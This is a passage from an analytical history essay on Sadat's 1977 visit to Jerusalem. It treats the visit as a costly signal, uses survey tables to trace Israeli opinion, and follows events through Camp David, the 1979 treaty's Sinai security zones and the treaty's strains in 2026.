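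Some evidence supports Cohen's argument. Tuhami had told Dayan in Rabat that Sadat considered Begin's government strong and had confidence in it. JTA's *Sadat Says He Decided to Negotiate with Begin* reports that Sadat later said he had always wanted to deal with Meir because she had "guts", and that Rabin had shown in 1975 that he was not a strong leader.

But a leader can be strong in this sense, able to get an agreement through his own parliament, and still be willing to make one. Ceausescu had vouched that Begin wanted peace, as well as that he was strong. Sadat had also offered terms to Meir's government in 1971, so he had not waited for Begin. The military argument is stronger, because Weizman also saw that the Egyptian army was in no state to fight. That explains why Sadat gave up on war, but it does not show that he would have kept negotiating if Israel had offered nothing. His dejection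 in January suggests that he might not have.

Uri Avnery, a former Knesset member who edited the magazine *Haolam Hazeh*, accepted the reasons for calling the visit a costly signal. He wrote on 23 November that Sadat had endangered his life and his regime and had fully recognised Israel's existence, while Begin had given nothing in return, "not even a piastre with a hole in it". Avnery thought the visit was a gift from heaven to Begin and could not understand why people were congratulating Begin.

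Boaz Evron, in *Yediot Aharonot*, gave Begin more credit. He imagined earlier prime ministers listening to their experts, dismissing Sadat's offer as a propaganda balloon and worrying that Begin would attack them from the right if they accepted. Begin had nobody to fear on his right, and he invited Sadat within days. He gave up little by doing so, but Sadat could not have come without the invitation. Avnery's complaint about land was fair in November 1977, although Begin later made large concessions in Sinai.

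### One visit, different lessons

Robert Jervis argued in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976) that people fit new evidence to their existing beliefs, and that this is often sensible because most evidence is ambiguous. Israeli reactions to the visit fit his account fairly well. Begin had expected peace to start with Egypt, and he took Sadat's promise as a historic achievement. Gur had expected deception and was still sceptical afterwards. Cohen believed both before and after the visit that toughness worked.

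Prior beliefs do not explain why Weizman, who began as a hawk, became Sadat's warmest supporter in the cabinet. Todd Hall and Keren Yarhi-Milo's 2012 article *The Personal Touch* offers another explanation, arguing that leaders treat their face-to-face impressions of each other as evidence of sincerity, alongside the costly signals that most theories emphasise. Sadat assured Weizman that he was a man of his word. An insincere leader could have said the same, but Weizman had watched Sadat say it and believed him.

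Gamasy, the Egyptian war minister, had thought the visit a mistake, but he got on so well with Weizman, his Israeli counterpart, that he told Eilts the two of them could make peace in eight hours if the politicians left them alone. Sadat had thought Dayan the one good man in Begin's government, but he stopped liking him after Dayan, on the drive from the airport, pressed Boutros-Ghali for a separate peace.

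Meeting Sadat did not affect everyone the same way. Dayan talked to him at length and still told Israelis to keep their guard up, while Ben-Gal called the visit sincere without having been in the private talks. Impressions could also be wrong. When Begin presented his proposals to Sadat at Ismailia that December, many of the Israelis thought Sadat would have accepted them if his advisers had let him. Eilts, who knew Sadat better, said he had disliked the proposals from the start. The Israelis had misread his grunts, which he tended to make when he disliked something.

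## How Israeli public opinion moved

Unlike Weizman, most Israelis could not judge Sadat by talking with him in person. They watched him on television for two days and then read what he was saying in Cairo. A long-running opinion survey tracked their reactions, with separate questions about what Egypt wanted and what terms Israel should accept.

### The Continuing Survey

Tsiyona Peled's *Public Opinion in Israel* (1979) reports results from the Continuing Survey of Social Problems for October 1977 to June 1979. Peled worked at the Israel Institute of Applied Social Research in Jerusalem, which ran the survey with the Hebrew University's Communications Institute. Until 1973 the researchers questioned more than 2,000 people three times a year. During that year's war they switched to weekly rounds of 500 to 600 people, and by 1979 the rounds were roughly fortnightly. Interviewers visited Jewish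 adults at home in Jerusalem, Beersheba, greater Tel Aviv and greater Haifa.

The survey therefore left out Israel's Arab citizens. It usually left out small towns and villages too, although occasional checks there had found little difference from the cities. LAPOP's *Israel 1979 Technical Information*, a note on one round of the same survey, reports a sample of 490 adults over 20 that did not cover the West Bank and Gaza. With samples of that size, chance can shift a result by about four points either way, so small differences between rounds mean little. The totals also can't show which Israelis changed their minds.

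The table gives Peled's main results as percentages of the people questioned. Its third column of figures covers the months from the Camp David Accords in September 1978 to March 1979, when Carter travelled to Cairo and Jerusalem to complete the treaty.

| | Before Sadat's offer | Just after the visit | Between Camp David and Carter's trip | Latest round, 1979 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Believed Egypt was interested in peace | no figure | 94 | 50 | 73 |
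| Called Israel's situation good or very good | 22 | 55 | 13 | 27 |
| Thought the chances of a general peace had improved | no figure | 88 | no figure | 39 |

### What Israelis believed before the offer

Peled gives no figure for Israelis' belief in Egypt's intentions before the offer, so her results can't show how much the visit raised it. The nearest earlier evidence is a poll from July 1975, when Kissinger was negotiating the second Sinai agreement. *Israelis' views of Arab aims* (The Press, 1975) reported that 79 per cent of Israelis thought Egypt would attack within five years of any new agreement, and the same share thought it would not keep the terms. Four out of five believed that the Arabs' long-term goal was to exterminate them.

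These questions differed from Peled's, because an Israeli could think that Egypt was interested in peace for the moment and still expect it to attack within five years. Trust might also have grown between the two polls, since Egypt signed the agreement in September 1975 and had not attacked by the time Sadat made his offer. But most Israelis are unlikely to have trusted Egypt already in October 1977, when officials were about to treat Sadat's offer as a joke. The increase was probably very large, though its exact size is unknown.

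The experiments described earlier found that suspicious people are the hardest to reassure. When 94 per cent of a sample says that Egypt is interested in peace, many of the suspicious must be among them. But that percentage doesn't measure how confident each person was. In the earlier example, the visit raised one Israeli's belief that Egypt was peaceful from 0.20 to 0.71, enough to change his answer in a yes-or-no poll from no to yes. If every Israeli had changed in the same way, the poll would have jumped from 0 to 100 per cent, though each still had serious doubts. Fairly modest bad news could then have changed many answers back.

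### The rise before the landing

Some of the improvement came before Sadat's aircraft landed on the evening of 19 November. Three of Peled's questions have results from four rounds that autumn and several in the new year:

| Round | Israel's situation good | Government handling the general situation well | In a good mood most of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27–31 October 1977 | 22 | 55 | 40 |
| 9–11 November | 24 | 62 | 37 |
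| 16–20 November | 44 | 75 | 43 |
| 21–23 November | 55 | 81 | 61 |
| 18–19 January 1978 | 31 | 62 | 45 |
| 22–25 February | 22 | 48 | 44 |

The rating of Israel's situation rose by 33 points in under a month, including 22 points by the survey round of 16–20 November. Most days of that round came before Sadat landed, though some people answered afterwards. The earliest figure for belief in Egypt's interest in peace, 82 per cent, seems to come from the same round, but the online copy of Peled's table is damaged.

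Sadat's offer in the Egyptian parliament hardly affected how Israelis rated their situation. Their ratings rose once the Knesset had approved the invitation and the visit looked likely. By 18 November, Fahmy had resigned and Arab capitals were protesting, so Israelis could also see that the planned visit was hurting Sadat politically. This gave them some evidence of his sincerity before he left Cairo. Their personal mood, though, improved only once he was in Israel.

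### What live television added

The sociologist Elihu Katz, who later became scientific director of the institute behind the survey, thought the live broadcast explained much of the change. In *Media Events*, Dayan and Katz (1992) took the visit as a model for what they called media events. These are ceremonies that someone other than the broadcasters organises and announces, that broadcasters interrupt their normal programmes to show live, and that viewers feel they ought to watch. Many of them mark something that has already happened, as a state funeral marks a death, but Dayan and Katz argue that in Sadat's visit the ceremony was itself the event. When Sadat reviewed the guard of honour, viewers were watching an Arab president treat Israel as a legitimate state.

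Dayan and Katz credit the visit with reversing Israelis' belief that Egypt had warlike intentions. Israelis used to say their door was open but no Arab leader would walk through it, and then they watched Sadat do so. Dayan and Katz also doubt the claim, sometimes made by people who stress the secret diplomacy, that peace would have followed without television.

Liebes and Katz (1996), in *Staging Peace*, give four reasons why the broadcast mattered:

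1. Recognition depends on publicity, much as a couple becomes married when someone declares it in front of witnesses.
2. Israelis saw for themselves that Sadat would not give way on Sinai, so they had less reason to suspect their own government of bargaining badly.
3. Sadat talked to Israelis over their leaders' heads and presented himself as making a huge sacrifice, which gave him a moral claim to a larger one in return.
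4. The worldwide audience put pressure on the United States to provide the aid it had promised both sides.

The claim about moral obligation is the weakest of these. By the end of August 1978, the CIA reported a strong Israeli perception that Sadat, not Begin, was the intransigent one. People who felt indebted to Sadat would probably have been slower to blame him.

Liebes and Katz also point out that opinion changed while Sadat's terms stayed the same, and they infer that Israelis were responding to the man they saw on the screen. John Martin, who covered the visit for ABC News, describes such a response in the Wilson Center's *An American Journalist Looks Back*. At a school where immigrants were learning Hebrew, teachers stopped lessons so the pupils could watch Sadat, and one teacher said she could see the children change from one day to the next because "he was a human being suddenly".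 But a young man in the crowd outside a Tel Aviv television shop told Martin he was a little sceptical because the two leaders had not said they had achieved anything.

Peled's figures support only part of the argument for television. Two-thirds of the rise in the rating of Israel's situation had already occurred by the round that ended on 20 November, so news of the coming visit must have accounted for much of it. The jump in personal mood, from 43 to 61 per cent, fits the argument better. Hardly anyone in Israel can have missed the broadcasts, which Katz and Liebes (2007), in *‘No More Peace!’*, say covered almost every moment of the three days. Without a group of non-viewers, nobody could separate the effect of seeing the visit from that of knowing about it.

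Sadat could also tell different audiences different things despite the publicity. Liebes and Katz argue that he chose words in the Knesset that would reassure Israelis without committing him in the eyes of Arab listeners. For peace he used *salam*, which resembles the Hebrew *shalom*. They say Arab listeners would have understood it as a truce, whereas *sulh* means full reconciliation. He also cited the prophet Muhammad's treaty with the Jews of Medina, a story that ends, for Muslims who know it, with the Jews' betrayal and death. The point about *salam* is debatable, since it is also the ordinary Arabic word for peace. But a suspicious Israeli who knew Arabic could have found the broadcast less reassuring than his neighbours did.

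### How the optimism faded

The share of Israelis who called their country's situation good had fallen from 55 to 31 per cent by 18–19 January 1978, just after the first round of political talks collapsed. By late February it was back at 22 per cent, its level before the offer. The share who believed Egypt was interested in peace also seems to have dropped in January, to a little over half.

JTA's *Behind the Headlines Average Israeli is Confused* (18 January 1978) gives a journalist's impression of the change. Sadat had told interviewers that Israel was not reciprocating and warned that he might take "another stand". Israelis wondered which was the real Sadat, this one or the man who had come to Jerusalem. Hawks had always argued that Israel could not base a lasting settlement on the goodwill of one Arab leader, and now people doubted his goodwill as well. Even some moderates began to think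 Israel should take a harder line.

A fall like this could happen even if Israelis still remembered the visit. Suppose the man who believed in Egypt's peaceful intent with probability 0.71 hears Sadat's warning, and thinks a deceiver would be three times as likely as a sincere leader to give it. His belief falls to about 0.45, and his answer in a poll changes from yes to no. He may be wrong about the warning, because a sincere leader who had received little in return would also be angry. Palestinian gunmen killed 38 Israelis on the coastal road that March, but by February Israelis were already as gloomy about their situation as they had been before the offer.

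Peled had two explanations for the loss of optimism. The negotiations were difficult, and the visit had been so extraordinary that everything after it seemed unimpressive. In the spring of 1979 Israel returned the Sinai town of El Arish, and Sadat made a second visit to Israel, this time to Beersheba, but she could find no effect on public opinion. The theory of costly signals suggests another reason. Egypt had by then signed a treaty and broken with most of the Arab world, so Sadat lost little by visiting again and would have been just as willing to do so if he were only pretending to want peace.

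Liebes and Katz claim that the change in Israeli opinion lasted, even through the trauma of evacuating Sinai. But the change in how Israelis rated their country's situation did not last. Belief in Egypt's intentions partly recovered, to 73 per cent in the latest survey round, and 64 per cent trusted Sadat's sincerity. Three-quarters of Israelis were willing to be friends with Egyptians, and 55 per cent would have had them as guests. However, the treaty had been signed by then, and Israelis may have been responding to it more than to Sadat's visit eighteen months earlier.

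Although 73 per cent of respondents thought Egypt was interested in peace, only 52 per cent thought it would keep its promise to confine the conflict to politics.

That caution lasted for decades. In the BESA Center's *Israeli Attitudes Towards Egypt 40 Years After Sadat’s Visit* (2017), 81 per cent of respondents said the treaty helped Israel's security, but only 14 per cent thought Egypt's attitude to Israel was friendly.

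### What did not move

Few Israelis accepted Sadat's demand for a Palestinian state. In Peled's surveys, 86 per cent thought such a state would endanger Israel and 88 per cent opposed creating one. She calls this the strongest and most stable consensus in her results, little affected by the events of those two years. *A Difficult Quest for Peace* (2017), a compilation of academic polls by the Jerusalem Institute of Justice, an advocacy group, reports that nearly 90 per cent also saw a Palestinian state as a threat in the years after the 1973 war. In December 1987, 79.5 per cent still said that Israel should not allow one in the West Bank and Gaza.

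Peled thought many Israeli attitudes rested on a deep fear that the Arabs wanted to destroy Israel, whether or not it kept the occupied territories. Sadat could speak only for Egypt, not for the other Arab states.

Some Israelis welcomed Sadat while doing the opposite of what he asked. On the day he arrived, Martin met armed settlers who had just taken over a hilltop beside the West Bank village of Nabi Saleh. They told him they welcomed the visit and planned to watch it on television. Ariel Sharon, the agriculture minister, later wrote that the momentum towards an agreement made him build settlements as fast as he could, and he counted 64 in the West Bank over the next four years.

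In Sinai, by contrast, Israelis became willing to give up a great deal. In the 1975 poll, 56 per cent had said Israel must keep some of the peninsula. After Camp David, 70 per cent endorsed evacuating the Israeli settlements there, and 78 per cent thought the agreement's concessions were justified. The visit may have prepared them for this, but their government had also just agreed to it. Peled noticed that hawks approved of the government's actions even when they were dovish. Israelis had been similarly ready to follow their leaders after the 1973 war, according to the Jerusalem Institute of Justice. Then, 54 per cent said they would support a government that agreed to return most of the territories for peace, and 64 per cent said they would support one that refused.

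Attitudes to the West Bank were also somewhat flexible. The CIA cited a telephone poll from summer 1978 in which more than 60 per cent of Israelis would have returned some of it to get an agreement with Egypt at Camp David. Without a matching result from before the visit, the poll cannot show that Sadat changed anyone's mind. Many Israelis had been open to such a bargain for years. After the 1973 war, 69 per cent had opposed keeping the territories if that would destroy the chance of peace.

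For a while at least, the November 1977 visit persuaded Israelis who had always been willing to trade land for a real peace that an Arab leader was offering one, and their preferences did not have to change. Other Israelis could be just as sure of Sadat's sincerity and still refuse his terms, as many Israeli leaders did. A costly signal can therefore change what nearly everyone believes about a rival's intentions without changing what they want, and much of its effect on beliefs can fade within months.

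### Peace Now

In March 1978, some Israelis who feared that their government would waste Sadat's offer began to organise. In an open letter dated 7 March, 348 reserve officers and soldiers asked Begin to choose peace over settlements beyond the pre-1967 boundary. They warned that continuing to rule about a million Arabs would endanger Israel's character as a Jewish and democratic state, according to the Economic Cooperation Foundation's summary, *Officers' Letter (1978)*. In the text published by Peace Now, they also told Begin that the army's strength depended on its soldiers' identification with the country's path.

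Their campaign grew into Peace Now, Israel's largest peace movement. After it held a mass rally in Tel Aviv, the finance minister, Simcha Ehrlich, said the event "stank of a military putsch" because its organisers had used their military rank, according to JTA's *Growing Grass Roots Movements for and Against Begin's Peace Plan*. University professors then wrote to Begin too. JTA's *300 Religious Professors Add Their Names to the Peace Now Movement* reports that the religious signatories ranked peace above Israel's historic rights to the land. They objected to building settlements "at this hour", but not to settlements in principle.

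Peace Now did not represent a majority won over by the visit. A rally for Begin drew 40,000 to 50,000 people, and by the end of August 62 per cent of Israelis were satisfied with his performance, according to the CIA. The reservists wrote their letter after the excitement of November had gone, and their worry about ruling a million Arabs would have been just as strong if Sadat had stayed at home. Dayan and Katz explain the visit's influence more modestly, arguing that such an event can encourage people to express opinions they had kept quiet. That fits Peace Now fairly well. Sadat probably persuaded few hawks to give up the West Bank, but he gave Israelis who already favoured compromise an actual offer to campaign for.

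The campaign's effect on the two leaders is harder to judge. Sapir's *If Not Now When* says Sadat followed events in Israel closely and knew about the public pressure for withdrawal. According to the encyclopedia entry *Peace Now*, Begin later claimed the demonstrations had impressed him so much that he persisted with the treaty. At the time, however, he told a delegation from the movement that his policies represented the will of the voters, and his office gave no sign of being impressed.

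## From Jerusalem to Camp David and the peace treaty

On 26 November 1977, five days after he left Israel, Sadat invited every party to the conflict to Cairo to prepare for the Geneva conference. Only Israel, the United States and the United Nations accepted. The delegates met at the Mena House hotel on 14 December and achieved very little. That same week, Begin took his real proposals to Carter in Washington.

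Begin offered Egypt sovereignty over all of Sinai, but he wanted the Israeli settlers there to stay under Israeli protection. According to the Center for Israel Education's summary of the plan, he proposed political autonomy for the West Bank and Gaza without a Palestinian state. The inhabitants would elect a council of eleven to run local affairs, Israel would remain responsible for security and public order, and sovereignty would be left undecided.

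Begin presented the plans to Sadat on 25 December at Ismailia, on the Suez Canal. The two men could not agree even on a declaration of principles, so they set up a military committee in Cairo and a political one in Jerusalem. In early January, Israel began preparing ground for more settlement in Sinai. The political committee met on 17 January. At dinner that evening, Begin lectured Kamel, the Egyptian foreign minister, in front of the other guests, and the next day Sadat called his delegation home.

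Begin went back to Washington in March. By then Carter's plan for a comprehensive peace had stalled, and Sadat's visit had made a deal between Egypt and Israel alone the priority, according to the introduction to the Center for Israel Education's *Memorandum of Conversation between US President Jimmy Carter and Israeli Prime Minister* (2018). Carter still pressed Begin about the West Bank as well as Sinai, but made no progress on either. He read Begin a list of what Begin refused to do, including removing the Sinai settlers or leaving them there under UN or Egyptian protection.

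Dayan, Kamel and Cyrus Vance, the American secretary of state, tried again at Leeds Castle in England on 18 and 19 July. Dayan indicated that Israel would discuss sovereignty over the West Bank after five years, but they reached no agreement. Sadat had meanwhile asked Israel for a gesture of its own, the early return of the town of El Arish and Mount Sinai. The Israeli cabinet refused to hand over land for nothing in return, and Sadat sent home the Israeli military mission in Egypt. He thought he had already given Israel something by going to Jerusalem. But the theory of costly signals gives no reason to expect a concession in return, because Israelis had learned something about Egypt from the visit and kept that knowledge whether or not they gave anything for it.

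### Thirteen days at Camp David

In August Carter sent Vance to both leaders with handwritten invitations to Camp David, the presidential retreat in Maryland. They accepted at once. Samuel Lewis, the American ambassador to Israel, thought they did so because both had concluded that their own negotiations were finished. He recalls this in an interview published by ADST, an archive of American diplomats' memories. The State Department drew up modest goals for the summit, but Carter wanted a full peace and told his advisers that four or five days might be enough.

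Sadat gave Carter an unusual advantage. At their first working meeting, he presented a tough Egyptian proposal and, according to Quandt, three typed pages of concessions he was prepared to make later. Quandt's account appears in the notes to the Office of the Historian's *Draft Summary of Meetings*, the official day-by-day record. Carter therefore knew where Egypt would give way, while Begin saw only the proposal. The proposal, included in the Jewish Virtual Library's *Camp David Negotiations*, opened by invoking Sadat's "historic initiative", but its terms dismayed the Israelis.

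Sadat read the proposal aloud to Begin on 6 September. The next morning, as Eilts remembered it, Sadat pointed at Begin and told Carter that this man was responsible for all the problems. Sadat and Begin met once more with Carter that evening and then held no further negotiating sessions together. Americans carried proposals between them for the remaining ten days. At one point Weizman, the Israeli Sadat liked best, went to see him about Sinai and also suggested a deal that left the Americans out, according to the notes of Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser. Sadat, who trusted Carter more than Weizman, apparently refused, according to the source notes in the Office of the Historian's *Constructing Frameworks for Peace*.

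The Americans gave the Israelis a draft agreement on 10 September and argued over it with them until three in the morning. Carter then took a revised version to Sadat. On 13 September Carter spent almost eleven hours redrafting it with Aharon Barak, Israel's attorney general, and Osama el-Baz, an Egyptian diplomat. Because they were working from an American text, neither leader had to accept the other's proposal. This approach also suited two very different delegations. Lewis recalled that Begin worried over every word while his advisers pushed him towards an agreement, whereas Sadat cared about principles and overruled advisers who had not wanted him to come.

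The talks nearly failed over the Israeli settlements in Sinai. Weizman had led Sadat to think that Israel might give them up. According to Eilts, Dayan told Sadat on Thursday 14 September that no Israeli government could do so. Sadat decided to leave, asking "what's the use of coming here?" if he could not get even that. On Friday he told Vance that he would not sign an agreement with Carter alone, because if Begin stayed out, the concessions in it would become the starting point for more concessions in the next negotiation.

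Carter persuaded Sadat to wait until Sunday and told Begin that nobody would understand a summit that collapsed because Israel insisted on staying in Sinai. Begin reluctantly agreed to let the Knesset decide in a free vote whether to remove the Sinai settlements. If it voted no, there would be no treaty. Eilts places this agreement late on Thursday night, but the official record still lists the settlements as under discussion on Friday afternoon, so Begin probably agreed later than that.

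On the last day, a dispute over Jerusalem almost prevented the agreement. Carter had promised Sadat a public letter restating the American view of the city, and Begin was furious when he learned that it would describe East Jerusalem as occupied territory. The Americans rewrote the letter to refer to two earlier American statements at the UN without repeating their contents. Sadat and Begin accepted this and signed two documents at the White House that evening, 17 September.

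The document on Sinai set out the terms of a peace treaty. The other, on the West Bank and Gaza, had gone through eighteen drafts and become vaguer, according to Eilts. It provided for an elected Palestinian authority and a five-year transition, with talks on the territories' final status to begin by the third year. It left out Jerusalem and the future of the Israeli settlements.

### From the accords to the last withdrawal

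At the end of September the Knesset approved the accords and the removal of the Sinai settlers by 84 votes to 19, with 17 abstentions. Labour voted in favour, as Lewis had expected, while some of Begin's allies opposed him or abstained.

The two governments then spent six months negotiating the treaty. They disagreed about whether it would override Egypt's defence pacts with other Arab states, when they would exchange ambassadors, and how Israel would replace the oil it was getting from Sinai. Egypt also wanted a timetable for Palestinian self-rule. Carter flew to Cairo and Jerusalem in March 1979 to settle these points. Egypt agreed that the treaty would prevail over any conflicting obligation, and the United States promised Israel oil for fifteen years if it could not buy enough elsewhere. The Knesset approved the treaty by 95 votes to 18, and Sadat and Begin signed it in Washington on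 26 March.

By late January 1980 Israel had withdrawn from about two-thirds of Sinai, to a line running south from El Arish, and a month later the countries exchanged ambassadors. Israeli soldiers had to drag settlers out of the town of Yamit before the last forces left Sinai on 25 April 1982. Al-Jihad had killed Sadat six months earlier, so when Israel completed the withdrawal, Egypt was led by a successor whose intentions Israel had less evidence about. Taba, a small beach, stayed in dispute until arbitrators awarded it to Egypt in 1988.

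### What the treaty did that a visit could not

The visit might persuade an Israeli that Sadat wanted peace, but it placed no limit on what an Egyptian army could do if it returned to Israel's border. *Draft Framework for a Settlement in Sinai Prepared by President Carter* dealt with this by dividing Sinai into zones, and the treaty kept that design with some changes.

| Area | Carter's draft, September 1978 | Treaty, March 1979 |
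|---|---|---|
| Western Sinai, near the canal | One Egyptian division | One Egyptian division, up to 22,000 troops and 230 tanks |
| Central Sinai | Police and up to three border battalions | Police and four border battalions, up to 4,000 troops |
| Strip along the border and the Gulf of Aqaba | UN forces and lightly armed police | UN forces and lightly armed police |
| Strip on the Israeli side | UN forces and lightly armed police | Four Israeli infantry battalions, up to 4,000 troops |

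Egypt's tanks would have to cross well over 100 kilometres of desert before they could attack Israel, and Israel would see them coming. The zones therefore greatly reduced Gd, the gain a deceiver planning a war would get from recovering Sinai, while a peaceful Egypt still got its land back. They would also restrain Sadat's successors, who might not be sincere even if he was.

Zones work only if each side can tell whether the other is respecting them. In 1977 Gur was accusing Egypt of violating the earlier Sinai agreements, and even a false accusation of that kind can wreck a treaty. Outside observers give both governments a report that neither wrote, but they are useless if one side can send them away when it wants to fight. In May 1967 Nasser ordered UN troops out of Sinai shortly before he closed the Straits of Tiran. Carter therefore wrote that the UN force guarding the straits could leave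 only with the Security Council's approval.

The Security Council never supplied the force, because the Soviet Union opposed the treaty. In 1981 Egypt, Israel and the United States instead set up the Multinational Force and Observers, which took over in April 1982 and still patrols Sinai.

Phased withdrawal gave Egypt a reason to keep its word while Israel was still leaving. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the first part of Sinai is worth 5 to Egypt and the second part 4. If Egypt could gain 3 by breaking the treaty after the first withdrawal, it would lose the 4 still to come, so it would do better to wait. A patient deceiver would also wait, then attack once he had all of Sinai. The phases therefore protected Israel only until the withdrawal ended in 1982. After that, Israel relied on the zones and on Egypt's wish to keep its American aid.

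The aid also helped replace what goodwill could not, since Israel was giving up modern airfields and military training space. The United States promised Israel about $3 billion, including $800 million for two new air bases in the Negev desert, in addition to the military credits for Egypt. Israel could hand over Sinai only once, but American aid came every year, and Egypt could lose it at any time by going to war.

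Carter's mediation solved a different problem. By the summer of 1978 Sadat and Begin disliked each other, and each feared that the other would treat a concession as the starting point for the next round of bargaining. Sadat could tell Carter in confidence what he would concede, and Carter could then offer it to Begin as part of a deal. If Begin refused, Sadat had conceded nothing to him.

### Whether the treaty needed the visit

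The usual argument for the visit's importance has three premises:

1. In 1977, distrust was preventing a settlement between Egypt and Israel.
2. The visit reduced that distrust.
3. With less distrust, Israel could agree to leave Sinai.

If all three are true, the visit helped bring about the treaty. The treaty depended on the visit only if it is also true that nothing else would have reduced the distrust enough in those years.

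Good evidence supports the first premise, although distrust was only one obstacle. Israel rejected Jarring's 1971 plan even though it included demilitarised zones, partly out of distrust and partly because Israel intended to keep some of the land. In early 1978 Israeli ministers believed that Egypt wanted peace, but the two sides had not agreed on zones, monitors or a timetable, and the talks collapsed. This rough comparison suggests that Israel needed both some trust and some protection in case that trust proved wrong.

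The second premise is true of November 1977, but much of the visit's effect had worn off before Camp David. Israeli optimism had faded by February 1978, and Sadat could hardly bear to be in a room with Begin. But after the summit, about half of Israelis still thought Egypt was interested in peace. Lewis also reports that Begin's advisers were eager for an agreement throughout, which would have made no sense if they expected Egypt to attack as soon as it had Sinai.

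Trust is weakest as an explanation for Begin's decision to give up the settlements. He refused in March and agreed in September, although Sadat had done nothing new in between to prove his sincerity. But by September Begin faced a deadline, and he had a nearly complete peace agreement that President Carter would blame him for losing. The visit probably mattered more in prompting Begin's offer of December 1977, which conceded Egyptian sovereignty over the whole peninsula, and in making a vote for withdrawal easier for members of the Knesset to defend.

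One rival explanation is that Israel had always been willing to trade Sinai. In June 1967, days after capturing it, the Israeli cabinet, which included Begin, secretly decided to offer Egypt peace based on the international border and a demilitarised Sinai. Ten years later Dayan discussed withdrawal with Tuhami in Rabat, two months before anyone in Israel expected Sadat to visit.

This shows that Israel objected in principle to leaving the West Bank but not to leaving Sinai. But the cabinet dropped its 1967 position within months, and Israel then built towns and airfields in Sinai that it wanted to keep. On 12 September 1978, a week into the summit, Dayan thought the Sinai dispute so hard to solve that he suggested reaching a separate agreement on the West Bank and Gaza. Israel would also trade land only for a real peace, so it still had to believe that the peace was real. Its willingness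 to trade Sinai explains why the visit could have so much effect there and so little on the West Bank.

American pressure, which others credit for the agreement, can't explain it alone. Carter did force the decision on the settlements, and it is hard to imagine Sadat and Begin finishing the agreement without him. But he had pressed Israel since early 1977, and before the visit he had not even managed to get the parties to Geneva. At Camp David he pressed Begin about both territories and got a full withdrawal from only one. The visit may also help explain why Carter took the risk of spending thirteen days at Camp David, since Sadat and Begin had already met in public and could not easily go back to pretending that peace was impossible.

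A third explanation is that the 1973 war led to peace by showing both sides what another war would be like. The war certainly made Israelis more willing to bargain, and it got the Americans involved. But Alterman points out that its effect was fading by 1977. Egypt controlled the canal, Israel still held most of Sinai, and Egypt could not expect to do as well in another war without surprise. No further withdrawal had followed the limited agreement of September 1975.

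The visit was not sufficient for the treaty, because the negotiations had failed by the following summer. It may not have been necessary either, since Dayan and Tuhami might have met in Bucharest and slowly worked out the same exchange in secret. But they would have had to resolve the dispute over the settlements without public pressure on Begin, then present the result to Israelis who had seen no sign of change in Egypt. That would probably have taken longer, and Carter had only three years left in office. The visit probably made a treaty much more likely during the few years when Sadat, Begin and Carter were all in power.

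### The separate peace

Sadat told the Knesset that he had not come for a separate agreement, but he signed one sixteen months later. His critics say the visit led to this result. Israel had wanted Egypt to recognize it, stop fighting, and leave the Arab military coalition. Sadat gave it recognition in November 1977, before he had received anything in return. The treaty gave Israel the other two in exchange for Sinai, so Egypt had little left to offer for the West Bank and Gaza.

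Later events support much of this. In August 1978 Sadat was still telling American officials that the talks could not continue without Palestinian self-determination, but by the start of the Camp David summit he no longer made a Palestinian state a condition, according to the Center for Israel Education. He kept his advisers from pressing the issue. A telegram published by the Office of the Historian records Egypt's complaint during the treaty negotiations that the proposed date for Palestinian elections had slipped from three months to six and then to a year, and had become a target that Israel might or might not meet.

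The worst dispute was over Israeli settlements. Carter believed that Begin had promised orally, on the last night at Camp David, to build no more in the West Bank and Gaza until a Palestinian authority existed. Eilts recalled that the Americans cabled Arab governments on that understanding, asking for their support. The next day Begin's letter offered a freeze of three months. According to the Center for Israel Education, Begin mentions only three months in the one known official transcript of the conversation, though Carter and Vance later remembered five years. The transcript supports Begin's side, but the surviving American records of the summit are incomplete summaries, as the Center notes elsewhere, so we can't tell from them whether Carter misheard Begin or Begin let him misunderstand. Carter never went back to Begin to insist on a longer freeze.

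In December 1978 the UN General Assembly rejected agreements on the Palestinians' future that the PLO had not helped to negotiate. The historian Rashid Khalidi has argued that Begin designed autonomy to rule out a Palestinian state, and that the Oslo accords of 1993 repeated the mistake. Critics also point out that peace with Egypt let Israel send its army north without fearing a second front. Israel invaded Lebanon in June 1982, six weeks after leaving Sinai.

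Defenders reply that Sadat gave the other Arab leaders a chance to join. The *Framework for Peace in the Middle East* invites the other parties to the conflict to take part and describes itself as a basis for peace between Israel and any neighbour willing to negotiate. King Hussein, Assad and Arafat all declined. Egypt had stood with them for ten years after 1967, but that had not recovered the West Bank either. If Sadat had made a Palestinian state a condition at Camp David, he would almost certainly have failed to regain Sinai, and the Palestinians would still have had no state.

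Eilts, who was not hostile to Sadat, took a position between the two. He thought Carter had hurried the last days of the summit and given away too much. He believed the Americans could probably have persuaded other Arab governments to accept even a vague document if they had secured a long settlement freeze in writing. He also blamed what came afterwards. Carter was busy with an election and the hostages in Iran, and Ronald Reagan's administration sent a minor official to talks where Israel had five ministers.

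The critics are right that Egypt lost its leverage, but they date the loss too early. Sadat could have refused a treaty at any time before March 1979, and he broke off talks in January 1978 to show it. The visit weakened him because he had broken with Syria and the PLO to make it. Their anger helped make him believable to Israelis, but it also meant that he could not easily return to them if Israel offered too little. By September 1978 he needed a concession from Israel, and Begin was willing to give him only Sinai.

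### The treaty in 2026

Egypt and Israel have not fought each other since 1973. Egypt withdrew its ambassador in 1982, after Israel's Lebanese allies massacred Palestinians in Beirut, but it kept the treaty. Mohamed Morsi, the Muslim Brotherhood president who governed in 2012 and 2013, also kept it, although his movement had always opposed peace with Israel.

The treaty is under more strain than it has been for many years. Visible security and diplomatic cooperation has fallen sharply since the war in Gaza began in October 2023, according to The Yeshiva World's *EGYPT'S TERMS*. Egypt's main fear is that Israel will push Palestinians from Gaza into Sinai. JNS's *Egypt FM* reports that Egypt's foreign minister, Badr Abdelatty, called this a red line in a 2026 interview and declined to say whether Egypt would respond with force. He also denied that the Camp David Accords had been a mistake.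 He said Egypt was fully respecting its commitments because they served its interests, and Israel was respecting its own "to some extent".

Some Israelis worry about Egypt's army. An opinion article, JNS's *This is not the country with which Israel signed a peace treaty*, warns that Egypt is expanding its forces and growing closer to Turkey, Qatar and China, but still calls the treaty vital to Israel. In spring 2026 Egypt held live-fire exercises with tanks and fighter aircraft in Sinai, near the border. Parts of the Israeli press treated them as a threat, but Egypt had coordinated them with Israel under the treaty's limits on deployments, according to Africanews' *Egypt conducts live-fire military exercise conducted near Israeli border* (2026). Without those rules, Israeli officials would have had much more trouble telling an exercise from preparations for an attack, as they did in 1973.

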